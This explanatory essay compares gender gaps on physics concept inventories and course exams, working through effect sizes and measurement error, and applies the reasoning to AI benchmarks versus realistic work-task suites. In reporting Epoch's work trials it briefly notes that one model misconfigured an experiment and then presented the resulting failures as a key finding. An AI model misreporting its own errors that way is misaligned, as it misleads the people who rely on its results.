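# Why a gap between groups can appear on a concept test and vanish on a course exam, and what that says about AI benchmarks

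## Concept inventories, course exams and AI benchmarks

In introductory university physics, men on average score higher than women on multiple-choice tests of concepts, while the difference on ordinary course exams is small or absent. *Exploring the gender gap in the conceptual survey of electricity and magnetism* (Henderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) found both results among the same 1,407 students, who took one course at the University of Arkansas. Men averaged 66% and women 60% on a concept test given after teaching, but both averaged 79% on the calculation problems in the course exams.

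Researchers have offered four main explanations. The questions may be unfair to women, the two tests may require different abilities, men may start the course better prepared in physics, or the conditions in which students take the tests may matter. People who evaluate AI models face a similar puzzle, because two models can score alike on a benchmark of short questions and differ on longer, realistic work, or the reverse. Nobody has established that the explanations for students also apply to models, and the strength of the analogy depends partly on what the tests contain.

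### How physicists build a concept inventory

A concept inventory is a standard multiple-choice test of understanding in one topic, with wrong answers based on common misconceptions. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published it with 29 questions in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992), and the current version, from 1995, has 30. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and none requires a calculation.

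One question describes a crash between a large truck and a small car, and students pick the statement that correctly compares the forces. By Newton's third law, the truck and the car exert equal forces on each other, but many students answer that the truck exerts the larger one. Hestenes and colleagues attribute this to what they call the dominance principle, in which students picture an interaction as a struggle and expect the bigger or more active party to push harder. Experience seems to support this belief, since the car is damaged more. But equal forces accelerate a lighter object more, so a car with a tenth of the truck's mass undergoes ten times the acceleration. In another wrong answer, neither vehicle exerts a force and the car crumples merely because it was in the way, which also matches a belief students hold about obstacles in general.

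The wrong answers attract students because they began as things students said. About half of the FCI's questions come from an earlier test, according to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, an entry on a website for physics teachers. Its developers collected students' answers in their own words, had experts review the questions, refined them in interviews and gave the resulting test to more than 1,000 students. For the FCI, Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students and Hestenes interviewed 16 beginning graduate students. The FCI's developers dropped two problems that people usually misread. They also published a table linking particular wrong answers to 28 misconceptions, so that teachers can interpret a class's errors as well as its score.

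Later developers follow much the same routine, which *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2014) describes. Developers gather students' ideas, write the answer options in students' wording, and check in interviews that people who choose the right answer do so for the right reason. Experts then judge whether the questions are correct and important. After revising the test, the developers give it to large numbers of students at several institutions, check the statistics, and revise again.

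Plausible wrong answers can pull scores below chance. A student who guesses blindly among five options gets 20% on average, and instructors often find that their students do much worse. Scores can also overstate understanding. In the FCI interviews, students fairly often chose the Newtonian answer for a non-Newtonian reason, so Hestenes and colleagues treat all but high scores as an upper bound on understanding.

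In *Gender gap on concept inventories in physics*, Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2013) name three other widely used inventories. The Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE) also covers mechanics. The other two cover electricity and magnetism. The Arkansas study used the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism (CSEM) as its concept test, and the other is called the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA).

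Teachers usually give an inventory at the start and end of a course. McGinness (2025), in *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory*, credits part of the FCI's influence to its plain language, which lets people who have never studied the topic attempt it. Inventories were originally meant to show whether the teaching had worked, and their developers cared more about the class average than about any one student's score. Research on gender uses them for a different purpose.

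### The course exam

A course exam is a graded test that instructors write for a particular course, and in physics it consists mostly of problems to solve. Its questions can closely resemble those on a concept inventory, as a pair of examples from Henderson and colleagues shows. Both questions involve an object at rest with a radius of 4 cm and a stated density of electric charge. In the first, the student has to find the magnetic field 10 cm from the object's centre. Charges at rest produce no magnetic field, so the answer is zero and the student does not need the numbers. In the second, the student has to calculate the electric field at the same point. If the object is a sphere, its volume times the charge density gives the total charge, and Coulomb's law then gives a field of about 720 newtons per coulomb. The researchers class the first question as conceptual and the second as quantitative.

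The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur put both kinds of question on one exam. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls reading that students who could recite Newton's third law still said the truck exerted the larger force. His first reaction was "Not my students…!", but their scores on the concept test shocked him. So he opened a 1991 midterm with a conceptual question about what happens in a simple circuit when someone closes a switch, and ended it with a conventional problem on the same physics that required students to set up and solve two equations.

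Students answered the two questions, which covered the same topic, in the same sitting. For 52% of them, the two scores were within three points of each other. Another 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual question, and only 9% did worse on the calculation. Some students got zero on the conceptual question and full marks on the calculation. Mazur concluded that students can learn recipes for solving problems without understanding the underlying physics. He did not compare men with women, so his result does not explain a gap between them.

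Course exams also differ considerably. *Gender Differences in Both Force Concept Inventory and Introductory Physics Performance*, by Docktor and Heller, reports one of the largest sets of scores, collected at the University of Minnesota. Students there practised on "context-rich" problems, which describe a realistic situation, leave out cues about which physics applies, and often include unnecessary information. Solving them takes more than substituting numbers into a formula. On each test during the term, groups of three or four also solved one problem together for a quarter of the score, so a "course exam score" may partly reflect group work.

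### Measuring a gap

A group gap is the difference between the average scores of two groups on the same test. On the CSEM in Arkansas it was 66 minus 60, or 6 percentage points. Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how widely students' scores spread, and so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread. The result is the effect size, d:

d = (66 − 60) / 16 ≈ 0.37

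Where the two groups have different standard deviations, researchers combine them into one, giving the larger group more weight. Santoso, Setiaji and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring gender differences in the Force Concept Inventory*, use the standard formula, in which n is the number of students in a group and s its standard deviation:

combined s = √( [ (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² ] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

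A d of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though some education researchers prefer 0.4 for medium and 0.6 for large.

A gap between groups can grow in points while shrinking in effect size. Before teaching began, the Arkansas men averaged 29% on the CSEM and the women 24%, a gap of 5 points. Hardly anyone knew the material, so the scores lay close together, and Henderson and colleagues put the effect size (d) at 0.46. By the end of the course, the gap had grown to 6 points but shrunk to 0.37 standard deviations. A claim that the gap grew or shrank is therefore incomplete without the unit.

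Effect size also depends on test length. Luck affects scores more on a short test and widens their spread, so a short test tends to show a smaller d than a long one for the same difference in ability. Each Arkansas student's calculation score is based on about 14 exam problems, while the CSEM has 32 questions. But with 1,084 men and 323 women, luck would rarely move the difference between the averages by more than a couple of points, so it probably does not explain much of the contrast between a 6-point gap and a tie at 79%. That contrast is a divergence, meaning a group gap that differs in size or direction between two tests.

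These gaps are differences between group averages and do not describe individuals. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a d of 0.37 would put more than a third of the women above the men's average. Dividing students into two groups is also a simplification. *Enriching gender in PER* (Traxler, Cid and colleagues, 2015) criticised physics education research for treating gender as a fixed trait with two values and men's results as the standard that women fail to reach. Traxler also co-wrote the Arkansas study, which still uses two categories because the university's data held nothing finer. The Arkansas researchers add that they do not claim the patterns are inherent or apply to any particular student.

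### What a score is evidence of

Researchers cannot observe a student's understanding of force directly, so they infer it from the student's marked answers. Psychologists call such an unobservable attribute a construct, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of AI models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.

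The FCI has no questions on the conservation of momentum or energy, as *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020) points out, and most mechanics courses teach both. So the FCI could be a good test of the Newtonian idea of force but a poor test of mechanics as a whole. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts the philosophical position that validity is a property of the test with the position that it is a property of how someone interprets a score. The physics case favours the second position. Someone could use the same scores to claim that men scored higher on the CSEM or that men understood more physics, but the claim about understanding needs much more support.

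*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. One is that the questions cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to test. Another is that scores agree with some outside measure of the ability, including later performance in the real world. Scores should also correlate with scores on tests of related abilities and not with scores on tests of unrelated ones.

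Hestenes and colleagues doubted that a course exam is a good outside measure for a concept inventory. They argued that experienced teachers learn to avoid problems that students find too hard, including most conceptual ones, so exams end up with questions that students can answer with minimal understanding. On that account, when a student does well on the exam but only moderately on the FCI, the exam is at fault. Hestenes and colleagues were defending their own test, though Mazur's circuit questions give them some support. A difference between results on two tests does not by itself show which is at fault, and both may be sound tests of different things.

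### Narrow benchmarks and realistic task suites

A narrow benchmark is a fixed set of short, automatically scored questions or tasks that developers use to compare AI models. A typical one is GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems. The model gives a short answer, and a program marks it correct if it exactly matches the stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, notes that the ability at issue is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is much broader than the word problems.

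A realistic task suite is a set of whole pieces of work, close to what people are paid to do, and usually judged by experts or actual use. A small task might be writing a correct database query from a plain-language request and a description of the database. Bean and colleagues count this as a complete real-world task. A larger task might be writing a legal document that lawyers check for defects. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

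The items on any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and they may not represent that set well. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use calculators. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict its performance on the same problems with large numbers.

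Realistic tasks, too, are only a sample of the work they represent. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes a model's average benchmark score, the chance that a defect remains after a lawyer has reviewed the work, and the rate at which defects reach clients. Measuring one of these does not establish the other two. Similarly, the 14 problems that the instructor picked for the physics exam stand in for whatever the Arkansas students, most of them engineers, will later do with electricity and magnetism.

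In format, the concept inventory roughly matches the narrow benchmark, since both consist of short fixed questions that a machine can mark, and the course exam roughly matches the realistic task suite. The pairing may be reversed when we compare how test takers reach their answers. The inventory was designed to catch people who had memorised procedures, and some of Mazur's students solved conventional exam problems by following a recipe.

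A physics study averages over hundreds of men and women, whereas an AI benchmark usually compares one model with another and averages over questions. An effect size for students divides the gap between groups by the spread of scores among test takers. A pair of models has no such spread, so the effect size has no direct counterpart there.

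## How large the gender gap is on inventories and on exams

On the two main mechanics inventories, the FCI and the FMCE, men outscore women by about 13 percentage points before teaching and 12 points after it. These are weighted averages that Madsen and colleagues calculated from the published studies. On the 30-question FCI, 12 points is three to four questions. Before teaching, men were ahead in every study, by 8 to 19 points. After teaching, the gap varied more, from 1.5 points to almost 25. It grew in some courses and shrank in others, with no clear relation to the teaching method.

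In electricity and magnetism the gap is smaller and less regular. On the BEMA and the CSEM it averaged 3.7 points before teaching and 8.5 points after, and in some courses women scored slightly higher. Madsen and colleagues advise against reading much into the gap before teaching. Most students arrive with some idea of how thrown balls and pushed boxes behave, but few have any idea about magnetic fields, so almost all of them score about what they would by guessing at that point. Statisticians call this a floor effect, which occurs when a test is too hard to separate people who know a little from people who know nothing.

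The gender gap is modest compared with the effect of teaching method. Physics teachers often report a class's normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved. A class that rises from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.5. In mechanics, the average gain was 0.43 for men and 0.37 for women. This difference of 0.06 is about a quarter of the 0.25 difference between traditional lecture courses and courses in which students discuss and solve problems in class.

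Most of this evidence came from North America. Santoso and colleagues later analysed scores from before teaching in 38 studies of the FCI, 17 of them from other regions. The average effect size (Hedges' g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples) was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.70. If scores follow a bell curve, about 27% of women would score above the men's average. The effect size also agrees with the earlier figure in points, since 0.61 of a standard deviation is about 12 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20.

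The average gap of 0.61 is a poor guide to any particular class, because individual studies found gaps ranging from −0.15, with women slightly ahead, to 1.5. About 91% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. According to the statistical model, a new study could find a gap from 0.21 to 1.15 in North America, or from 0.03 to 0.98 elsewhere.

Santoso and colleagues also conclude that the gap is larger in North America (0.68) than elsewhere (0.51), but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They tested whether both averages are zero, which nobody would expect, rather than whether the two averages differ from each other. From their figures, the difference is 0.17, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate) of about 0.09. That puts the difference 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold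 of 1.96. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing the gap on an inventory with the gap on an exam.

### Gaps on course exams

Instructors' own exams show much smaller gaps. In the four studies that Madsen and colleagues compared, the exam gap ranged from 0 to 4.5 points. Kost, Pollock and Finkelstein found the largest gap, in men's favor, over seven semesters of a course at the University of Colorado. In the same course, the gap on the FMCE after teaching was 10.7 points. Women there scored 4.5 points higher than men on homework and participation. That helps to explain why final grades differ less than exam scores, with men 0 to 2.8 points ahead across the studies. Equal final grades are therefore weak evidence that men and women scored equally on the exam.

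Docktor and Heller provide a closer comparison, because all 5,636 of their Minnesota students took both the FCI and a final exam. The 4,375 men and 1,261 women came from 40 autumn classes, taught by 22 instructors between 1997 and 2007. On the FCI, men led by 15.3 points before teaching and 13.4 points after it. They led by 3.9 points on the final exam and by 1.5 points in the course grade. The exam gap is small, but it is more than six times its standard error of 0.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

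The gap is also larger on the FCI than on the final exam when measured as an effect size. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 19 points on both tests, so the effect size was about 0.7 on the FCI after teaching and about 0.2 on the final exam.

In the Minnesota data, the FCI gap shrank by as much as 8 points in one class and grew by as much as 7 in another between the start and end of the course. Docktor and Heller found that chance alone could account for this spread, even though the instructors ran their courses differently. A report that the gap closed or doubled in a single class may therefore reflect chance rather than teaching.

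Exam gaps of about 4 points also appear at the University of Pittsburgh, in Karim, Maries and Singh (2025), *Do evidence-based active-engagement courses reduce the gender gap in introductory physics?*, which first appeared in 2018. The researchers mainly tested whether active teaching narrows the inventory gap, and found that it did not. They also list final exam scores for four courses, with the men and the women each divided into thirds by their inventory score before teaching. Men had the higher exam average in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only three of the 12 gaps were statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce so large a gap less than one time in 20 if the true averages were equal. Averaging the thirds puts men about 4 points ahead in each of the four courses, a gap that a reader could miss by counting only the significant results.

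In the two Pittsburgh mechanics courses, the same students showed an FCI gap of 10 to 12 points after teaching, which is similar to the pattern at Minnesota. In the lecture-based electricity course, however, men led on the CSEM by only 2 to 6 points, depending on which students are counted, and they led by about as much on the exam. An inventory gap therefore does not always exceed the exam gap, particularly in electricity and magnetism, where inventory gaps are smaller.

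*Gender differences in conceptual understanding of Newtonian mechanics* (Bates, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) reports results from three British universities. Men at Edinburgh, Hull and Manchester led on the FCI by 11 to 19 points before teaching and by 8 to 10 points after it, but there was no significant gap on the final exams at any of the three. The paper gives no exam scores, and few women took part: 45 at Edinburgh, 60 at Manchester and 6 at Hull. With so few women, an exam gap had to reach about 0.35 standard deviations at Edinburgh, 0.29 at Manchester and almost 0.9 at Hull to count as significant. A gap like Minnesota's, about 0.2, would usually have gone undetected at all three, so the British result is compatible with either a tie on the exams or a gap of that size.

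A null result is more informative when it comes from a study with many more students. In *Gendered Performance Differences in Introductory Physics*, Dew, Perry and colleagues (2020) collected the exam scores of more than 10,000 students at Texas A&M University between 2007 and 2019. They converted each score into standard deviations above or below its class average, so that a hard exam in one year would not distort the comparison. The data cover two calculus-based courses and two algebra-based courses.

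In the calculus-based mechanics course, men led by 0.24 standard deviations on the first exam. The gap was not significant on the second exam, and it was 0.07 on the third and 0.11 on the final. The calculus-based electricity course had no significant gap on any exam. Men led by about 0.07 on its final, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.17 for 2,793 students. That interval excludes any gap close to the usual one on the FCI, whereas the British samples could not exclude a moderate gap.

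In algebra-based mechanics the gap reversed, with women leading by 0.13 on the third exam and 0.16 on the fourth and receiving slightly higher final grades. In algebra-based electricity, men led by 0.14 on the first exam, and the other exams showed no significant gap.

Dew and colleagues had no record of students' gender, so they inferred it from first names and left out the 17% of students whose names were not clear enough. Any remaining errors would make the gaps look slightly smaller than they are. A larger limitation is that the Texas data include no concept inventory, so the contrast between small exam gaps in Texas and large inventory gaps compares different groups of students. The Texas students would probably have shown an inventory gap too, given how regularly the FCI gap appears elsewhere.

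Malespina, Seifollahi and Singh (2025), in *Bioscience students in physics courses with higher test anxiety have lower grades*, studied two physics courses at Pittsburgh for students of biology and health, in which most of the students were women. Men scored higher on exams in the first-semester course. The second-semester course had no exam gap, and neither course had a gap on homework. This study also lacks an inventory, and only about 200 students took each course. In introductory mechanics, the exam gap favoured men at Pittsburgh and women at Texas, although most of the students at both universities were women.

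"Vanishes" is therefore too strong a word for most of these exams. In Minnesota, Colorado and Pittsburgh, men still led by around 4 points. In Texas the gap was smaller, and women sometimes scored higher. Arkansas is the only case where the exam gap disappeared among students who also showed a gap on the inventory.

### The Arkansas scores

Henderson and colleagues collected their data over ten semesters, from autumn 2007 to spring 2012, in a course with the same lead instructor throughout. They had five sets of scores for 1,084 men and 323 women: the CSEM before and after teaching, the conceptual questions from the twice-weekly laboratory quizzes, and the conceptual and quantitative questions from the course exams. The table gives each group's average ± standard deviation.

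| Questions | Men (%) | Women (%) | Gap (points) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSEM before teaching | 29 ± 11 | 24 ± 8 | 5 | 0.46 |
| CSEM after teaching | 66 ± 16 | 60 ± 16 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Laboratory quizzes, conceptual | 73 ± 12 | 70 ± 13 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Course exams, conceptual | 75 ± 16 | 72 ± 18 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Course exams, quantitative | 79 ± 16 | 79 ± 16 | 0 | 0 |

The effect size falls from 0.37 on the CSEM to 0.19 on the conceptual exam questions, and then to zero on the quantitative questions in the same exams. The same students produced all these scores, and every question in the analysis was multiple choice, so neither a difference in who took which test nor the answer format can explain the fall. The researchers also matched the subject matter fairly well by leaving out the exam on light rays, which the CSEM does not cover. No question from the CSEM appeared anywhere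 else in the course.

The exams also contained problems for which students wrote out their own solutions, but Henderson and colleagues did not analyse those. The tie at 79% therefore covers only the multiple-choice calculations, and men or women may have done better on the rest. The researchers also excluded 444 of the 1,851 students who finished the course, because those students had not answered every CSEM question both times. This probably matters little, since the CSEM averages hardly change when most of them are included.

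These results all come from one course at one university. Henderson, Stewart and Traxler (2019) followed up with five large samples from three universities in *Partitioning the gender gap in physics conceptual inventories*. They found that differences in exam averages or university admission test scores explained very little of the inventory gap. One sample was 3,663 pairs of FCI scores from a mechanics course, so the finding is not limited to the CSEM.

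### Testing whether two gaps differ

To show that the gender gap differs between an inventory and an exam, a researcher has to test the difference between the two gaps. Many studies instead report only that the gap is significant on the inventory and not on the exam, which is not enough. Suppose men lead by 0.20 standard deviations on the inventory and 0.15 on the exam, and each figure has a standard error of 0.09. Only the inventory gap is significant, because it is 2.2 standard errors from zero and the exam gap is 1.7. But the two gaps differ by just 0.05 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

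In Colorado, Pollock randomly assigned half of an electricity and magnetism class to take the CSEM and the other half to take the BEMA. According to Madsen and colleagues, there was no significant gender gap on the CSEM, while the gap on the BEMA grew during the course. The two inventories cover much the same physics, and random assignment should have made the two halves of the class similar, so the gap may depend heavily on the choice of questions. But each half gives only a rough estimate of the gap, and without a statistical test comparing the two estimates, the difference could also be due to chance.

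Henderson and colleagues' figures make it possible to carry out such a test. When the gap is fairly small, the standard error of an effect size depends almost entirely on the number of people in each group:

standard error of d ≈ √(1/1,084 + 1/323) ≈ 0.063

This applies to both the CSEM and the exam questions, because the same students answered both. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps also depends on r, the correlation between students' scores on the two tests:

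standard error of the difference ≈ 0.063 × √(2 × (1 − r))

The correlation matters because the same sampling luck affects both gaps. If the women in the sample happened to be unusually strong students, their averages would be too high on both the CSEM and the exam, and much of that error would cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. The more strongly the two sets of scores correlate, the more of the error cancels.

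An r of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption, because in the Pittsburgh courses Karim and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.8 between students' inventory scores and their scores on mostly quantitative final exams. With r at 0.5, the expression under the square root equals 1 and the standard error stays at 0.063. The gaps differ by 0.37 (0.37 minus 0), which is almost six standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.25 to 0.49.

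In Arkansas, the CSEM gap and the gap on quantitative exam questions really did differ, and this conclusion does not depend much on the assumption. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, the standard error would rise to 0.09 and the difference would still be about four standard errors. Rounding cannot explain the difference either. Two averages that both round to 79% can differ by almost a point, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which would reduce the difference to 0.31.

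The Minnesota figures support an equally firm conclusion. The FCI gap after teaching exceeded the exam gap by 9.5 points. Each gap has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.85 points, and less if students who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. The difference is therefore at least 11 standard errors from zero. The exam gap is also clearly above zero, so the two tests can diverge without the gap vanishing on the exam.

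The comparison within the Arkansas exams is less secure. Men led by 0.19 on the conceptual questions, and there was no gap on the quantitative ones. That difference is three standard errors if r is 0.5 but only about two if there is no correlation, and rounding could reduce it further. Henderson and colleagues note that the gap on conceptual exam questions would no longer be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests they ran. Comparing questions within one exam is the cleanest comparison of all, because the same students answer both kinds in the same sitting. The result suggests a real difference between kinds of question, but one more study of this size could considerably strengthen or weaken the evidence.

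### Measurement error and ceiling effects

Two tests can also show different gaps because one of them measures less precisely. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between students, as opposed to luck on the day. If luck affects men and women equally, it leaves the gap in points unchanged but shrinks the effect size, as it does on a short test. The shrinkage follows a simple rule:

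observed d = true d × √reliability

If half the variation in scores is luck, the reliability is 0.5 and its square root is 0.71, so a true effect size of 0.40 appears as 0.28. The gap would disappear only if the reliability were zero, meaning the scores were all luck. Unreliability also cannot turn a lead for men into a lead for women.

The rule allows a rough check of how much of the Arkansas divergence is due to the small number of exam questions. A formula by Kuder and Richardson estimates reliability from the number of questions, the average score and the standard deviation. It treats all the questions as equally hard, so its estimates tend to be a little too low. It gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the 32 questions of the CSEM and about 0.58 for the 14 or so quantitative exam questions.

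The CSEM gap of 0.37 then corresponds to a true gap of 0.37 / √0.75, or about 0.43. If the exam questions had measured the same thing as the CSEM, the gap on them should have been 0.43 × √0.58, or about 0.33, but it was zero. Lower reliability therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the difference and leaves 0.33 unexplained, which is still around five standard errors. Comparing the gaps in points leads to the same conclusion more directly, because random error does not change the expected gap in points, and the gap went from 6 points on the CSEM to none on the exam questions.

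The smaller drop in the gender gap, from the CSEM to the conceptual exam questions, is less certain. The formula gives these exam questions a reliability of about 0.52, so the CSEM gap should have appeared on them as about 0.31. The observed gap was 0.19. The difference of 0.12 is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence. The instructor's conceptual questions may show a smaller gap than the CSEM does, or much of the apparent drop may come from there being fewer of them.

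Ceiling effects, by contrast, do change the gap in points. When a test is easy, strong students run out of questions to get right, so a group that is further ahead has less room to show it. On the FCI at Manchester, men's average rose from 79% to 89% and women's from 66% to 82%, so the gap fell from 13 points to 7.5. The gap narrowed even though women gained a slightly smaller share of the points still open to them. Men began with 21 points left to gain and women with 34, and Bates and colleagues calculated normalised gains of 0.49 for men and 0.46 for women.

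A ceiling effect may also explain a well-known result from Harvard. Lorenzo, Crouch and Mazur reported that the gender gap on the FCI was no longer statistically significant in fully interactive classes, but the Harvard students had very high scores. In Minnesota, Docktor and Heller also found a smaller gap where scores after teaching were higher, and they suspect that men there were reaching the top of the scale. The Colorado researchers, whose students scored lower, could not reproduce the Harvard result.

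A ceiling on scores could have shrunk a gap on the quantitative exam questions in Arkansas, but it probably didn't hide one. The average was 79% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so a bell curve would place about one student in ten above 100%, and those students would instead get the maximum score. The other nine-tenths would still score higher if they were slightly better at physics, so the ceiling would shrink a gap between groups by only about a tenth, from 6 points to a little over 5. The conceptual questions on the same exams were nearly as easy, with averages of 75% for men and 72% for women, and a gap still appeared on them.

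In Minnesota, men's FCI scores after teaching bunched near the maximum. Because of this ceiling effect, the measured gap of 13.4 points probably understates how far ahead the men were. If so, the difference between that gap and the 3.9-point gap on the final exam is larger than in the published scores.

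## When AI models tie on one test and differ on another

Reports that AI models do very well on benchmarks and badly on real work are usually based on one of three comparisons. These comparisons are easy to confuse, and only one matches the physics finding.

Some reports compare a single model's scores on two tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a set of office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, the same model met 65% of the graders' requirements. This difference in level may mean only that the office tasks are harder or the graders stricter. Similarly, the Arkansas men scored 13 points higher on the exam calculations than on the CSEM, which isn't considered puzzling.

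Other reports compare two models on both tests. Both models face the same increase in difficulty, so difficulty alone does not explain why one falls behind, unless scores bunch at the top or bottom of the scale. This parallels the physics finding, with two models in place of men and women.

Still other reports compare models with human professionals. This is relevant to how much work AI could take over, but the comparison is structured differently, because graders usually judge the model's work against the professional's.

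Without an effect size for a pair of models, we can't tell whether a ten-point gap on one AI test is larger or smaller than a ten-point gap on another. But ties and changes of order don't depend on the tests' units. The clearest evidence that the gap between two models changes from one test to another is therefore a tie on one and a clear gap on the other, or a different winner on each.

### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work

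Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026 the top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand. Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

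These two models tie on an index built from benchmarks but differ on the longer work, which is the reverse of the pattern in physics.

Epoch had run a round of the same kind in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

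The graders scored each model by the share of requirements it met on a rubric, which listed what Epoch would also require of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% does not mean a task is two-thirds of the way to automation, because a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

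Two of the October failures show what the missing third can contain. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. A benchmark with a stored correct answer for each question would rarely expose either mistake.

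In October, however, the two companies' leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks. Their ECI scores were 166 and 169. A month later, both successors scored higher on the ECI, but only Anthropic's scored higher on the work tasks, rising from 65% to 82%. If the two rounds were equally hard and the graders equally strict, OpenAI gained several ECI points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without improving on the work tasks.

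### How firm the 17-point gap is

Eleven tasks are not many. Suppose the November round was the same size, and that Fable's lead over Astra varied from task to task with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the average lead would be s/√11, and with so few tasks a 95% confidence interval extends 2.23 standard errors either way:

margin = 2.23 × s / √11 ≈ 0.67 × s

A lead of 17 points is then distinguishable from zero only if s is below about 25. A spread of 25 would mean that Fable led by about 40 points on some tasks and trailed by nearly 10 on others, which is quite possible for work as varied as drawing charts and planning experiments. The gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the gaps in Arkansas or Minnesota, which were each measured on more than a thousand students.

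Larger test suites give more precise estimates. Mercor, a company that builds tests with working professionals, publishes *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards that includes multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between two models has a margin of roughly 7. A 17-point gap would be well outside that margin.

The tie on the index is also approximate. An earlier calculation by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, against 169 and 166 in late October. The models had not changed, so the estimates can evidently move by two or three points. That imprecision could hide a small lead on the index, which might explain part of the gap on the work tasks. Between its two versions, Fable gained 8 points on the index and 17 on Epoch's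 tasks, or about 2 points on the tasks for each index point. At that rate, a hidden lead of 2 index points would explain about 4 of the 17 points that separate the two models on the tasks, leaving 13 unexplained.

Two models can also tie on an index because each leads in a different subject. When Lee separated the benchmarks by subject, GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score of any model, at 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Tasks that drew mainly on software skills could therefore show a gap between two models that were almost level overall. Whether the same thing happened with their successors in November depends on which abilities Epoch's tasks require.

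### Realistic suites that disagree with one another

GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on another realistic suite, GDPx, so we can't conclude that Fable 5.2 is the better worker and that the index failed to show it. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx to cover fields in which it expects the most advanced models to be worth paying for, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners. They report that Astra ranked first overall but did badly in software engineering, and they call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

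GDPx is a very hard test. The best model scored 12% when the test launched at the start of November, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Epoch's tasks are closer to the daily work of a small research organisation, with a fair amount of design and writing. Both suites are realistic, but they sample different jobs. The November finding was therefore only that Fable 5.2 did better at Epoch's work, which doesn't establish that it did better at real work in general.

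An earlier pair of models also tied on one set of professional tasks and differed on another. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. GPT-5.5 scored from 21.1% to 24.0% depending on the software that ran it, so the 2-point difference between the models is effectively a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

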